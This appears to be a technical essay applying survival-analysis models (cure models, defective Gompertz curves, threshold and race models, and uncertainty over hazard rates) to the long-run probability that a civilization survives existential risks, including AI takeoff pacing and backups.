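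Putter and Andersen think that cure models are rarely the right choice in medicine. They argue that nobody is cured of death from all causes, and that if the event of interest is narrower, the model should include the other causes of death. Their example is a group of 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. In a cure model that ignores other deaths, patients over 30 appear slightly more likely to be cured than younger ones, at 87 against 84 percent. But when Putter and Andersen model relapse and death together, the older patients have a much higher rate of death in remission, which means that many of them never relapsed because they died first.

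The same problem is starker for civilizations. If a pandemic destroys a civilization before it develops advanced AI, that civilization will never suffer an AI catastrophe, and an analysis that tracked only AI could wrongly classify it as safe.

*Competing-Risk Cure Models* (Sanyal, 2026) reviews 26 methods and sorts them by what "cured" means. In 18 of them, cure is global, so a cured individual is immune to every event in the model. In the other eight, cure is cause-specific, so a cured individual can still fail from another cause. In these terms, Growiec and Prettner's tree gives a probability of cause-specific cure, while existential security requires something close to a global cure.

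Cause-specific cure also occurs in politics. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik 2008) separates democracies that last because they have consolidated from those that last only because circumstances are favorable. Svolik's later paper, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), looks for a point at which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and permanently. It finds that new democracies reach such a point for military coups but not for takeovers by their own leaders.

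Some models give each cause its own cure probability and multiply these to get the probability of global cure. If humanity had an 80 percent chance of being permanently safe from AI and a 90 percent chance of being permanently safe from engineered pandemics, its chance of being permanently safe from both would be 72 percent. If any cause has no chance of a cure, the product is zero, as with the background hazard in Growiec and Prettner's footnote. Multiplying assumes that the cures are independent, which is doubtful here, since an aligned AI might also stop pandemics. Without that assumption, the probability of being safe from both could be anywhere from 70 to 80 percent.

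Another approach, used in *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026), divides the population into one cured group and one vulnerable group for each cause of failure. The 20 percent of vulnerable worlds in the calibrated example might split into 15 percent that fail because of AI and 5 percent that fail because of a pandemic. Eliminating the danger from AI would not necessarily raise π from 80 to 95 percent, because some of the worlds saved from AI might be destroyed by a pandemic a century later. As Sanyal explains, a model of this kind describes only the failures that actually happen, and doesn't determine when a unit would have failed from some other cause.

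## Defective distributions: a hazard that fades fast enough

A survival curve can level off even if nobody in the population is immune. Suppose every patient who has a certain operation is at risk of a wound infection, and the risk halves each week as the wound heals. Most patients never get an infection, even though they faced the same risk as those who did.

The weekly probabilities of infection add up to less than one, which makes the distribution of infection times defective. As *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains, the remainder is the probability that the failure time is infinite, meaning that the failure never happens. A mixture cure model has a separate parameter for this cure fraction, whereas in a defective distribution the fraction follows from the size of the hazard and how fast it falls.

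### The defective Gompertz distribution

A Gompertz hazard changes by the same percentage every year. In its usual form it rises, as human mortality does in adulthood. According to Peres, de Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula*, Cantor and Shuster introduced the defective form in 1992. Its hazard falls:

h(t) = a × exp(−bt).

Here a is the hazard at the start and b is its rate of decline. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives

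H(t) = (a/b) × (1 − exp(−bt)).

As t grows, exp(−bt) shrinks to zero and H(t) approaches a/b. The survival curve therefore levels off at exp(−a/b). The total hazard is the same as if the hazard had stayed at its initial level for 1/b years and then stopped.

Suppose the risk in the first century is 10 percent and the hazard halves every century. The second century adds half as much hazard as the first, the third a quarter as much, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, the whole future contains twice the hazard of the first century, and the survival probability plateaus at 0.9², or 81 percent. (In the formula, a is about 0.00146 per year and b about 0.0069.) The risk is 5.1 percent in the second century, 2.6 percent in the third and about 1 in 4,900 in the tenth.

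A slower decline gives a much lower plateau. The chance of lasting forever is 44 percent if the hazard halves every 500 years and 21 percent if it halves every 1,000 years. Small differences in near-term risk therefore have large effects on long-run survival. With a 10 percent risk in the first century, the Gompertz plateau is 60 percent if the risk in the second century is 8 percent, but only 37 percent if it is 9 percent.

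Statisticians like this distribution partly because it can describe populations with or without a cured group. Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Approach for Bayesian Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Cure-Survival Outcomes* that an analyst doesn't have to choose between the two beforehand. If the fitted hazard rises, everyone eventually fails, and if it falls, the survival curve levels off above zero. In data from a trial of antiepileptic drugs, the fitted hazard fell, which suggested that some patients were cured of their seizures.

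But the Gompertz family builds in the opposite assumption to the Weibull's, that any falling hazard leaves some chance of lasting forever. Two analysts could see the same decline in risk over a few centuries and disagree about whether lasting forever is possible because they chose different formulas.

Peres and his coauthors consider it an important limitation that the defective Gompertz hazard can only fall. A civilization's greatest danger may still lie ahead, for example if it is about to develop a destructive technology. *Regression Modeling for Cure Factors on Uterine Cancer Data* (Silva Neto, Louzada Neto and Tomazella, 2025) uses a more flexible version, which raises the probability of having failed by time t to a power. When the power is 2, this can describe a civilization that suffers a catastrophe only after two independent layers of protection have both failed.

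If each layer's hazard halves every century and the first-century risk is again 10 percent, the risk of catastrophe is still 9.9 percent in the second century and 5.8 percent in the third. Anyone who looked only at the first two centuries would see almost no improvement, although each layer had been getting more reliable. The plateau is 72 percent instead of 81.

### Ord's shrinking risk

Ord's illustration of a risk budget, with risks of 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on in successive centuries, is a discrete version of the same curve. The probability of surviving every century is

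0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × …

To calculate this product, convert each century's risk x into a hazard, −ln(1 − x), which equals x + x²/2 + x³/3 + …, and add up the hazards:

- The x terms add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1.
- The x²/2 terms add up to 0.00005/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.000263.
- All the remaining terms add up to about 0.000001.

The total hazard is therefore about 0.100264, and exp(−0.100264) is 0.904598, which matches Ord's figure of about 90.46 percent. Most of the danger comes early. Survival falls to 93.7 percent after ten centuries and 90.5 percent after fifty, so all later centuries together lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

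Ord assumes that the probability of catastrophe falls by a tenth each century, whereas in a Gompertz model the hazard falls by a tenth. The difference hardly matters at such low risks. The matching Gompertz curve levels off at a survival probability of 90.44 percent.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) uses an exact discrete form of the Gompertz curve. The probability of surviving the first year is p, and the probability of surviving each later year is the previous year's probability raised to a power r between 0 and 1. The chance of surviving forever is then

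p × p^r × p^(r²) × … = p^(1/(1 − r)).

The exponent 1/(1 − r) is the number of "years at risk", or how many years at the initial danger level would be as dangerous as the entire future. It is 2.5 years for r = 0.6, ten centuries for Ord's example, and two centuries for the calibrated Gompertz curve.

Ord's result depends on the low starting risk as well as on the decline. If the risk in the first century were 10 percent and the hazard fell by a tenth each century, the total hazard would again equal that of ten centuries at the starting level, but survival would level off at 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. To reach Ord's 90 percent from this higher starting risk, a civilization would have to eliminate almost all of the danger after the first century.

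Adding one copy a year can make the risk of losing data decline geometrically. *Survival Strategies* considers data stored on hard drives that each have a 50 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the owner keeps one copy in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, the chance of losing every copy halves each year. The data then have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever, the same as their chance of lasting 1.79 years at the initial risk. This calculation, like Sandberg and Armstrong's for backups, assumes that the copies fail independently.

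### A safety margin that drifts away from failure

Some survival models describe the process that leads up to a failure. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models in which failure happens when a fluctuating quantity first reaches a threshold. In one example, the quantity is the distance between management's and labor's positions during a strike, and the strike ends when the distance reaches zero. For a civilization, the quantity could be a safety margin, such as how far its defenses are ahead of its most destructive technology.

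Suppose that the margin starts at x₀ and changes by an average of μ per century, with random fluctuations whose variance is σ² per century. If μ is negative, the margin is certain to reach zero, and the time this takes follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. If μ is positive, the distribution becomes defective, because the margin may drift away from zero and never touch it. The probability that it ever reaches zero is then exp(−2x₀μ/σ²), so survival levels off at

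1 − exp(−2x₀μ/σ²).

This model can match the calibration's 10 percent first-century risk, with survival leveling off at 81 percent, as in the Gompertz curve. This requires the margin to grow each century by an average of about 0.68 times its initial size, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 times that size. The hazard starts at zero, because a margin can't vanish in an instant, and peaks after about 40 years. The risk is 5.4 percent in the second century and 2.3 percent in the third.

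If the drift is upward, a larger initial margin makes eventual catastrophe much less likely. In this example, doubling the margin cuts the chance from 19 percent to 3.6 percent. But without drift, fluctuations eventually bring a margin of any size down to zero.

Upward drift isn't enough either if the margin has a ceiling. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001) studies a process with five levels above the failure state. The process tends to move away from failure, since it moves up at a rate of 1.5 and down at a rate of 1. But it can't rise above the fifth level, and eventually a run of downward moves takes it to failure. Its hazard settles at a constant 0.037 per unit of time, which makes failure certain. Without a top level, a process starting at level five would have an 87 percent chance of never failing. A civilization is in the same position as the capped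 process if there is a limit to how far its defenses can get ahead of the threats it faces.

A civilization may also need several margins at once. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) gives each cause of failure its own defective inverse Gaussian distribution and assumes that the causes are independent. The overall chance of never failing is then the product of the separate plateaus, so it is above zero only if every margin drifts upward.

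Lee and Whitmore remark that if a model of this type includes every possible cause, eventual failure is generally assured. That is true of patients, but it is disputed for civilizations, so we can't carry it over from medicine as a premise when arguing that catastrophe is inevitable.

### A limited number of threats

A total hazard can also be finite because the number of threats is limited. Putter and Andersen describe the promotion-time model, which comes from research on the growth of cancer cells. After treatment, a patient may have zero, one, or several remaining cells that could start a new tumor. Each cell takes a random time to produce a detectable tumor, and the patient relapses when the first tumor appears.

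For a civilization, the cells become latent threats, such as undiscovered technologies that would each cause a catastrophe sooner or later. Suppose that the number of threats, N, follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, the standard distribution for counts of independent rare events. Let F(t) be the probability that a given threat has struck by time t. If the threats are independent, a civilization with N of them survives to time t with probability (1 − F(t))^N. Averaging over all possible values of N gives

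S(t) = Σ exp(−θ) × θ^N/N! × (1 − F(t))^N = exp(−θF(t)).

Every threat eventually strikes, so F(t) tends to one and survival levels off at exp(−θ), the Poisson probability that there are no threats.

If each threat has a constant hazard b, then F(t) = 1 − exp(−bt), and the formula becomes the defective Gompertz curve with θ = a/b. In the calibrated example θ is about 0.21, so 81 percent of worlds contain no latent threat, 17 percent contain one and 2 percent contain more than one. In this model the worlds that last forever were safe from the start, but a model in which every world is at risk and the hazard fades gives the same curve.

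Sanyal reviews a version of the model in which treatment removes some of the latent causes before they act. If a similar measure removed each threat with probability one half, θ would fall to about 0.105 and the plateau would rise from 81 to 90 percent. In this model, unlike a simple split into safe and vulnerable worlds, removing one threat makes a world safe only if there are no others.

The exp(−θ) formula assumes that the number of fatal threats follows a Poisson distribution. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) instead considers a civilization facing an unknown number of threats, where each additional threat is less likely than the last by a constant factor. If θ is the expected number of fatal threats, the chance of survival is then 1/(1 + θ). For θ = 0.21 this is 83 percent, close to the Poisson result of 81 percent, but for θ = 3 it is 25 percent instead of 5 percent. The average number of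 fatal threats is the same in both models, but in the second they are more concentrated in a few very dangerous worlds, which leaves more worlds with none.

Ord suggests that human activity may produce only a limited number of novel risks, for example because technology eventually reaches a ceiling. The promotion-time model needs an assumption like this. If new threats kept appearing at a constant rate and each eventually struck, their expected number would grow without limit and the survival curve would have no plateau.

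### One curve, two stories

Any survival curve with a plateau has the form of a mixture cure model, whatever process produced it. Take a curve S(t) that levels off at some π between 0 and 1, and define

S0(t) = (S(t) − π)/(1 − π).

At time zero S is one, so S0 is one as well. S0 never rises, because S never rises, and it falls to zero as S approaches π. It is therefore an ordinary survival function for a group in which everyone eventually fails. Rearranging the definition gives

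S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S0(t),

which is the mixture formula, with a share π of safe worlds and a share 1 − π of doomed ones.

A mixture model's survival curve can also arise without a safe group. The model's population hazard has a finite total of −ln π, and if every world had exactly this hazard, the survival curve would be the same.

For the calibrated Gompertz curve, the equivalent mixture has 81 percent safe worlds and 19 percent doomed ones. The hazard in the doomed worlds starts at 0.77 percent a year and declines slowly towards 0.69 percent. Because that hazard is almost constant, the Gompertz curve stays very close to the earlier mixture of 80 percent safe worlds and 20 percent vulnerable ones with a constant hazard.

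Peres and colleagues use this equivalence to simulate patients from a defective Gompertz distribution. They first label each patient as cured with probability equal to the plateau, then draw failure times for the rest. The simulated data have the right distribution whether or not real patients divide into cured and uncured groups in advance.

We therefore can't tell from failure times alone which explanation is true, even with a perfect record of millions of civilizations. Putter and Andersen relate this to a known problem with frailty models, in which individuals differ in some hidden way that multiplies their hazard. A mixture cure model is a frailty model in which the multiplier is either zero or one. Statisticians can identify a frailty model from survival times only if they also have data on how individuals differ, such as their age, and make assumptions about how those differences affect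 the hazard.

The death rate after a heart attack, for example, is very high at first and then falls sharply. Aalen and Gjessing note that a frailty model, in which some patients have a much higher risk than others, fits the data well. But they also offer a different explanation, in which all patients start in a critical state and survivors move away from it. Doctors can investigate further by examining patients as they recover. The equivalent for a civilization would be to examine its defenses directly, since its survival so far fits both explanations.

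The explanations differ in what they imply about the survivors. In a world that was always safe, survival did not depend on luck, and someone with enough knowledge could have predicted it. If the hazard faded for everyone, the survivors faced the same 19 percent total risk as the civilizations that failed. In that case, calling the others "doomed" means only that they will happen to fail.

Both accounts give a civilization that survives the first century a 90 percent chance of lasting forever (0.81/0.9), up from 81 percent at the start. If worlds come in two types, the chance rises because survival is evidence of being in a safe world. If all worlds face the same fading hazard, it rises because half of the total hazard has passed.

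A second civilization could help distinguish the two models if it lived under the same conditions as the first but out of reach of the first one's catastrophes. If those conditions determine whether a world is safe, the first civilization's failure would mean that the second would also fail. If both faced a fading hazard and their luck was independent, the second would still start out with an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

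The two accounts also imply different effects from temporary protection. If the hazard fades for everyone, halving it during the first century alone would raise the plateau from 81 to about 85 percent. If 19 percent of worlds are doomed from the start, the same reduction would only postpone their failure.

The table compares the Gompertz curve with the calibrated curves from earlier sections, including the Weibull curve with k = 0.5 and the mixture with 80 percent safe worlds. The Weibull curve has the lowest risk in the second century, but its survival probability falls to zero in the long run. All four curves leave out background hazard from other causes.

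| Curve | Risk in the second century | Survival at 100 years | Survival at 1,000 years | Survival at 10,000 years | Survival at 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 percent | 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent | effectively 0 |
| Weibull | 4.3 percent | 90 percent | 72 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Mixture cure model | 5.6 percent | 90 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
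| Defective Gompertz | 5.1 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent | 81 percent | 81 percent |

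## Models of how a civilization could become safe

The simplest model of how a civilization gets from danger to safety is a race between two events. An unsafe civilization suffers a catastrophe at a constant rate h and reaches permanent safety at a constant rate s, and its fate depends on which happens first. Mixture cure models and defective distributions don't describe this transition. In a mixture cure model, some worlds are safe from the start, and in a defective distribution, the hazard is already fading.

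### A race between catastrophe and safety

In any short interval, the chance that the race ends is proportional to s + h, and safety accounts for a share s/(s + h) of that chance. The share never changes, so the probability of surviving forever is

s/(s + h).

Suppose that a civilization has a 10 percent risk of catastrophe over a century if it stays unsafe throughout, so h is about 0.105 per century, and that reaching safety has a half-life of 100 years, so s is ln 2, or 0.693 per century. The probability of surviving forever is 0.693/0.799, or about 87 percent. The risk of catastrophe in the first century is 7.3 percent rather than 10 percent, because the civilization may become safe partway through. Raising h until that risk is 10 percent lowers the probability of surviving forever to 82 percent.

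The survival function is

S(t) = s/(s + h) + h/(s + h) × exp(−(s + h)t).

This is a mixture cure curve with a plateau at 87 percent, although every civilization started unsafe. Its second term falls at the rate s + h, or 0.8 per century, because civilizations that don't fail early usually become safe before they fail. Someone who fitted a mixture cure model to such data and read it literally would conclude that vulnerable civilizations face a hazard of 0.8 per century, more than seven times the true hazard.

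A civilization that is still unsafe after 1,000 years has the same 87 percent chance of lasting forever as it had at the start, because neither rate depends on its age. The exact timing of safety matters little here. If safety always arrived after 144 years, the model's average wait, the chance would be 86 percent.

Whether permanent safety is possible at all matters much more. If there is only a 50 percent chance that a civilization can ever reach it, its probability of surviving forever drops from 87 to 43 percent.

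### Safety that doesn't last

Suppose that a safe civilization can become unsafe again at a small rate r, for example because a treaty collapses or a new weapon defeats an old defense. Each loss of safety starts another race, and catastrophe comes first in 13 percent of these races. The chance that the civilization survives ten races is about 24 percent, and the chance that it survives an endless series of them is zero, so catastrophe is again certain.

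It may take a very long time, though. Civilizations lose their safety at the rate r, and a share h/(s + h) of these losses ends in catastrophe. When r is small, the long-run hazard is therefore about

r × h/(s + h).

If r is 1 percent per century, this comes to 0.13 percent per century, which gives a half-life of about 53,000 years.

| Years from now | Permanent safety | r = 0.01 percent per century | r = 1 percent per century |
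|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 percent | 93 percent | 93 percent |
| 1,000 | 87 percent | 87 percent | 86 percent |
| 10,000 | 87 percent | 87 percent | 76 percent |
| 100,000 | 87 percent | 86 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 million | 87 percent | 76 percent | 0.0002 percent |

Even with r at 1 percent, almost 99 percent of the civilizations that survive to a given late date are then in the safe state, where their hazard is zero. All of them still fail eventually. The survival curve plateaus only if safety is permanent, and even a current hazard of zero doesn't guarantee that.

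Safety can still be permanent if r starts above zero. If the chance of losing safety is 1 percent in the first century after reaching it and halves every century after that, the expected number of losses over all time is about 0.02, so the civilization has about a 98 percent chance of never losing its safety.

### State risk and transition risk

In the race model, an unsafe civilization's risk depends only on how long it stays unsafe. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* calls this "state risk" and gives the background threat from asteroids and supernovas as an example. "Transition risk" comes from a change, such as the introduction of a new technology, and a civilization faces it once per change.

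State risk and transition risk look different on a graph of the logarithm of survival, which is −H(t). State risk makes the line slope downwards, and a higher hazard makes it steeper. A transition that a civilization survives with probability w lowers the line by −ln w in a single step.

Sandberg concludes that reducing state risk early helps more than an equal reduction later, because the lower slope applies for longer. If a transition leaves the later hazard unchanged, its timing doesn't affect the chance of surviving to a distant date, and Sandberg suggests that we may want to put off such transitions indefinitely. But Sandberg also concludes that if a risky transition would reduce state risk, we should want it sooner, unless waiting makes the transition safer.

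For example, suppose that state risk is 10 percent per century and that surviving a transition with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe would end state risk permanently. A civilization that goes ahead now has an 80 percent chance of lasting forever, compared with 72 percent if it waits a century and the transition stays equally dangerous. Waiting improves the odds only if it cuts the risk of the transition to below about 11 percent.

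Transitions can also make catastrophe certain without any state risk. A civilization that faces a 2 percent risk at each transition has about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten of them, but it would not survive an endless series. It could avoid that series by halting technological development, but if there is any constant state risk, halting makes catastrophe certain. Much of the disagreement about whether slowing down is safe therefore depends on which kind of risk dominates.

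### Buying safety with economic growth

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone and let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology. A growing civilization passes through each level once, and the hazard it accumulates there is the hazard rate multiplied by the time it spends at that level. Faster growth shortens that time, so if the total hazard is finite, acceleration reduces it, even if dangerous technologies arrive sooner. If the total is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to long-run survival.

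They illustrate this by imagining a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If this happened enough times, catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

This version of the model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall at high levels of technology. Their second version supplies one by adding a planner who can give up consumption in exchange for safety. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes, the hazard is

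constant × A^α × x^β.

Better technology raises the hazard, and giving up consumption lowers it. While society is poor, extra consumption is so valuable that the planner sacrifices none, and the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to welfare and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety and the hazard then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that first grows and then shrinks as countries develop.

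A falling hazard isn't enough, as always, and the total is finite only under certain conditions:

- Safety spending must be able to outpace the danger (β > α). A society that held its consumption fixed and spent all further growth on safety would then see its hazard fall.
- The value of extra consumption must decline quickly enough. The parameter γ measures this decline and must be above 1. At exactly 1 the hazard falls only as c/t, and below 1 it settles at a positive level.
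- Technology must keep improving fast enough. Exponential growth is sufficient, but stagnation is not.

When these conditions hold, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, as in the defective Gompertz distribution. In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5. The hazard's long-run rate of decline is (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate, or 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard halves about every 170 years. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, it would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time to leave any chance of lasting survival.

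The simulated hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, close to the calibration's rate, and peaks about 25 years from now. It then declines so slowly that more than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak. The probability of surviving forever is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took some of these values from the economics literature but chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent illustrates the mechanism.

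The argument for acceleration also depends on safety keeping up with technology. In one counterexample, where safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, speeding up technology alone makes the total hazard infinite. The planner prevents this by responding to faster growth with stricter policy. A planner who expects a richer future acts earlier, because there is more to protect.

The real world probably has nothing like this planner. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of falling behind or being conquered can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology at any level of wealth. Rich rivals might therefore want safety and still not pay for it, and a model with a single planner describes that situation poorly.

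According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he considered an earlier version of the model the best argument for expecting risk to fall, but objected that it tied risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model withstands this criticism. Its hazard rises directly with technology, although the model still requires that society can make itself safer by consuming less.

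Transition risk weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, introducing it sooner does not change long-run transition risk. If running risky experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them in sequence, faster growth adds risk. Suppose technology advances at speed *v*, state risk is *a* per year, and transition risk is *bv*² per year. Each unit of progress takes 1/*v* years, so it adds a hazard of *a*/*v* + *bv*, which is lowest when *v* = √(*a*/*b*). The safest speed is therefore finite, but it is above zero whenever there is state risk.

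Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version focuses on this and concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, goes further and treats slowing down as a mistake in general. That doesn't follow, because growth can also be faster than the safest rate.

### A takeoff that ends the danger

Li Gan's 2026 models confine the race to a takeoff period of months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their 75 percent probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The example assumes that takeoff lasts 1.5 years at full speed and that the risk is about 40 percent if the government caps each company's risk. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain and give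 the numbers only as an illustration.

In Gan's main scenario, the cumulative hazard is ln 4. Half of this is state risk, which accrues each month a model is in use, and half is transition risk, which accrues with each gain in capability. Three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. Each month of safety research at the usual share of computing power adds knowledge that reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

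In one pacing policy, the lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. The drawback is that customers receive no service for 30 months.

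The benefit comes from safety research. If that research achieved nothing, a rule limiting the computing power for AI development would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the delay would keep the lab at each dangerous level for longer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also examines moving computing power from customers to safety research, which causes no delay and lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent.

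These policies lead to plateaus at 92, 98 and 49 percent, compared with 25 percent at full speed. The plateaus exist only because the models assume that the danger ends when takeoff ends, which is a cure assumption that Gan states openly.

To test it, suppose that the calibration's hazard of 10 percent per century remains after takeoff. That is about 1/560 of the hazard at the end of the paced takeoff, so nearly all of the danger is still gone.

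| Years after takeoff | Full speed | Paced takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 percent | 92 percent |
| 100 | 22 percent | 83 percent |
| 1,000 | 9 percent | 32 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 percent | 0.002 percent |

The paced civilization remains 3.7 times as likely to have survived at every date as a rushed one facing the same remaining hazard, but both probabilities approach zero. After about 80 years, the remaining hazard has added as much danger as the whole paced takeoff did. After about 1,240 years, the paced civilization is less likely to have survived than one that rushed through takeoff and became permanently safe.

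Gan also models danger after takeoff, but assumes that it fades. Safety knowledge keeps growing, so the later hazard shrinks by 8.3 percent a month, and its total equals less than a year at its initial level. When a quarter of the full-speed hazard falls after takeoff, a rule that sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, compared with 59 in the main scenario. This is good evidence that the rule's benefit doesn't depend on the danger ending abruptly, but it can't show that the danger would end, because the model assumes a hazard that fades fast enough to have a finite total.

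An international pause on AI development is closer to the reversible race, since either side can break it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to pull ahead, so the other would have less time to respond. In the main example, the countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. The rate r at which safety is lost would therefore rise during such a pause, but permanent safety requires it to fall.

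### Survival through backup copies

A civilization might also become safer by spreading out, so that no single disaster could destroy all of it. Sandberg and Armstrong's result for one backup depends on the risk to each copy already falling. If that risk is constant, any fixed number of copies will eventually fail together, so the number of copies has to grow.

The number of settlements can grow very slowly. Suppose that each settlement has a 10 percent chance of destruction per century, independently of the others, and that the survivors replace any losses by the start of the next century. With n settlements, the chance of losing all of them in one century is 0.1^n. If the number of settlements in century k is 1 + 2 × log₁₀ k, rounded up, the risk in that century is at most 0.1/k², and the sum of these risks over all centuries is finite.

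This civilization starts with one settlement and a 10 percent risk in the first century, as in the calibration. It needs three settlements after 1,000 years, five after 10,000, nine after a million and 15 after a billion. Its chance of lasting forever is at least 84 percent, even though no settlement becomes safer.

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a similar effect of population growth. If the sizes of disasters follow a power law, the chance that one is large enough to kill everyone falls as the population rises. If the population grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially, and many civilizations never go extinct. This is much more demanding than adding settlements. Halving the hazard every century might require the population to double every century, growing about a thousandfold in 1,000 years. If growth then stopped, the hazard would stop falling, and catastrophe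 would again be certain in the long run.

Sandberg cautions that this analysis may not apply if disasters grow along with the population. Settlements, like other backups, also remain exposed to shared dangers. Suppose each civilization faces a 1 in 1,000 risk per century from something that would destroy all its settlements at once, such as a hostile AI that could travel between them. More than half of these civilizations would be gone within 70,000 years, however many settlements they built.

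## How credence in very low hazards drives long-run survival

The models so far take the hazard as given, but nobody knows how dangerous the world is. This uncertainty changes the long-run forecast even if the danger itself never changes. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whose value we don't know. Our chance of surviving for a very long time then depends almost entirely on how much credence we give to very low values of λ.

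### Four possible worlds

Suppose someone considers four worlds equally likely, with risks of catastrophe of 30, 9, 0.9 and 0.1 percent per century. The average risk is 10 percent, which matches the calibration. The probability of surviving 1,000 years is 3 percent in the most dangerous world, 39 and 91 percent in the middle two, and 99 percent in the safest. The overall probability of survival is the average of these, 58 percent, compared with 35 percent under a constant risk of 10 percent per century.

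The middle columns of the table give the probability of being in each world, given survival to that date:

| Years from now | Overall survival | 30 percent world | 9 percent world | 0.9 percent world | 0.1 percent world | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 10 percent |
| 1,000 | 58 percent | 1 percent | 17 percent | 39 percent | 43 percent | 2.3 percent |
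| 10,000 | 33 percent | 0 | under 0.01 percent | 31 percent | 69 percent | 0.35 percent |
| 100,000 | 9 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.03 percent | 99.97 percent | 0.1 percent |

The most dangerous world accounts for three quarters of the risk in the first century but has almost no effect on survival beyond 1,000 years. After 10,000 years, the overall probability of survival is about 12,000 times what it would be under a constant risk of 10 percent per century.

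In general, let a prior be a probability distribution that expresses how likely someone considers each value of λ. Survival is then

S(t) = E[exp(−λt)],

where E means the average over the prior. Averaging the hazards first and then calculating survival gives exp(−E[λ]t), which is too low whenever λ is uncertain. Reliability engineers have long known a version of this result. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) credits Proschan with proving in 1963 that a mixture of constant failure rates always has a falling failure rate.

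If two worlds have constant hazards λ₁ < λ₂, the probability of surviving to time t in the more dangerous world is exp(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t) times the probability in the safer one. This ratio goes to zero as t grows, however small the gap between the hazards. The more dangerous world's share of the overall survival probability therefore also goes to zero, whatever credence short of certainty it had at the start.

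### From discount rates to hazards

Economists know this argument from valuing distant benefits. At a constant discount rate r, a dollar received at time t is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, which has the same form as survival under a constant hazard. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers several scenarios with different rates and averages the discount factors, exp(−rt), instead of the rates. As t grows, the high-rate scenarios make up a shrinking share of that average, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate in any scenario.

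Weitzman also shows that when the rate in each scenario is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, with each scenario weighted by its remaining share of the total. Applied to hazards, the average hazard falls quickly while the surviving worlds have very different hazards, and more slowly as their hazards become similar.

Economists disagreed about what to average when discount rates are uncertain. Some pointed out that averaging an investment's future values instead of its present values makes the effective rate rise towards the highest possible rate. This choice doesn't arise for hazards, because the probability of surviving is by definition the average of the survival probabilities in the possible worlds.

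Disagreement among experts can have the same effect as one person's uncertainty. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists and found that the spread of their opinions makes the effective discount rate decline significantly over time, even if each economist believes in a constant rate. Likewise, if forecasters each believed in a different constant hazard, the hazard in their pooled forecast would fall over time.

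Sozou arrived at similar mathematics in 1998 while explaining why people and animals prefer immediate rewards. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, describe the idea with the example of an animal that stores food, which another animal may steal. If the hazard of theft is known and constant, the value of the stored food should decline exponentially with the delay. If the hazard is unknown, the animal should average over the possibilities. Sozou showed that when the prior for the hazard is an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly

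1/(1 + kt).

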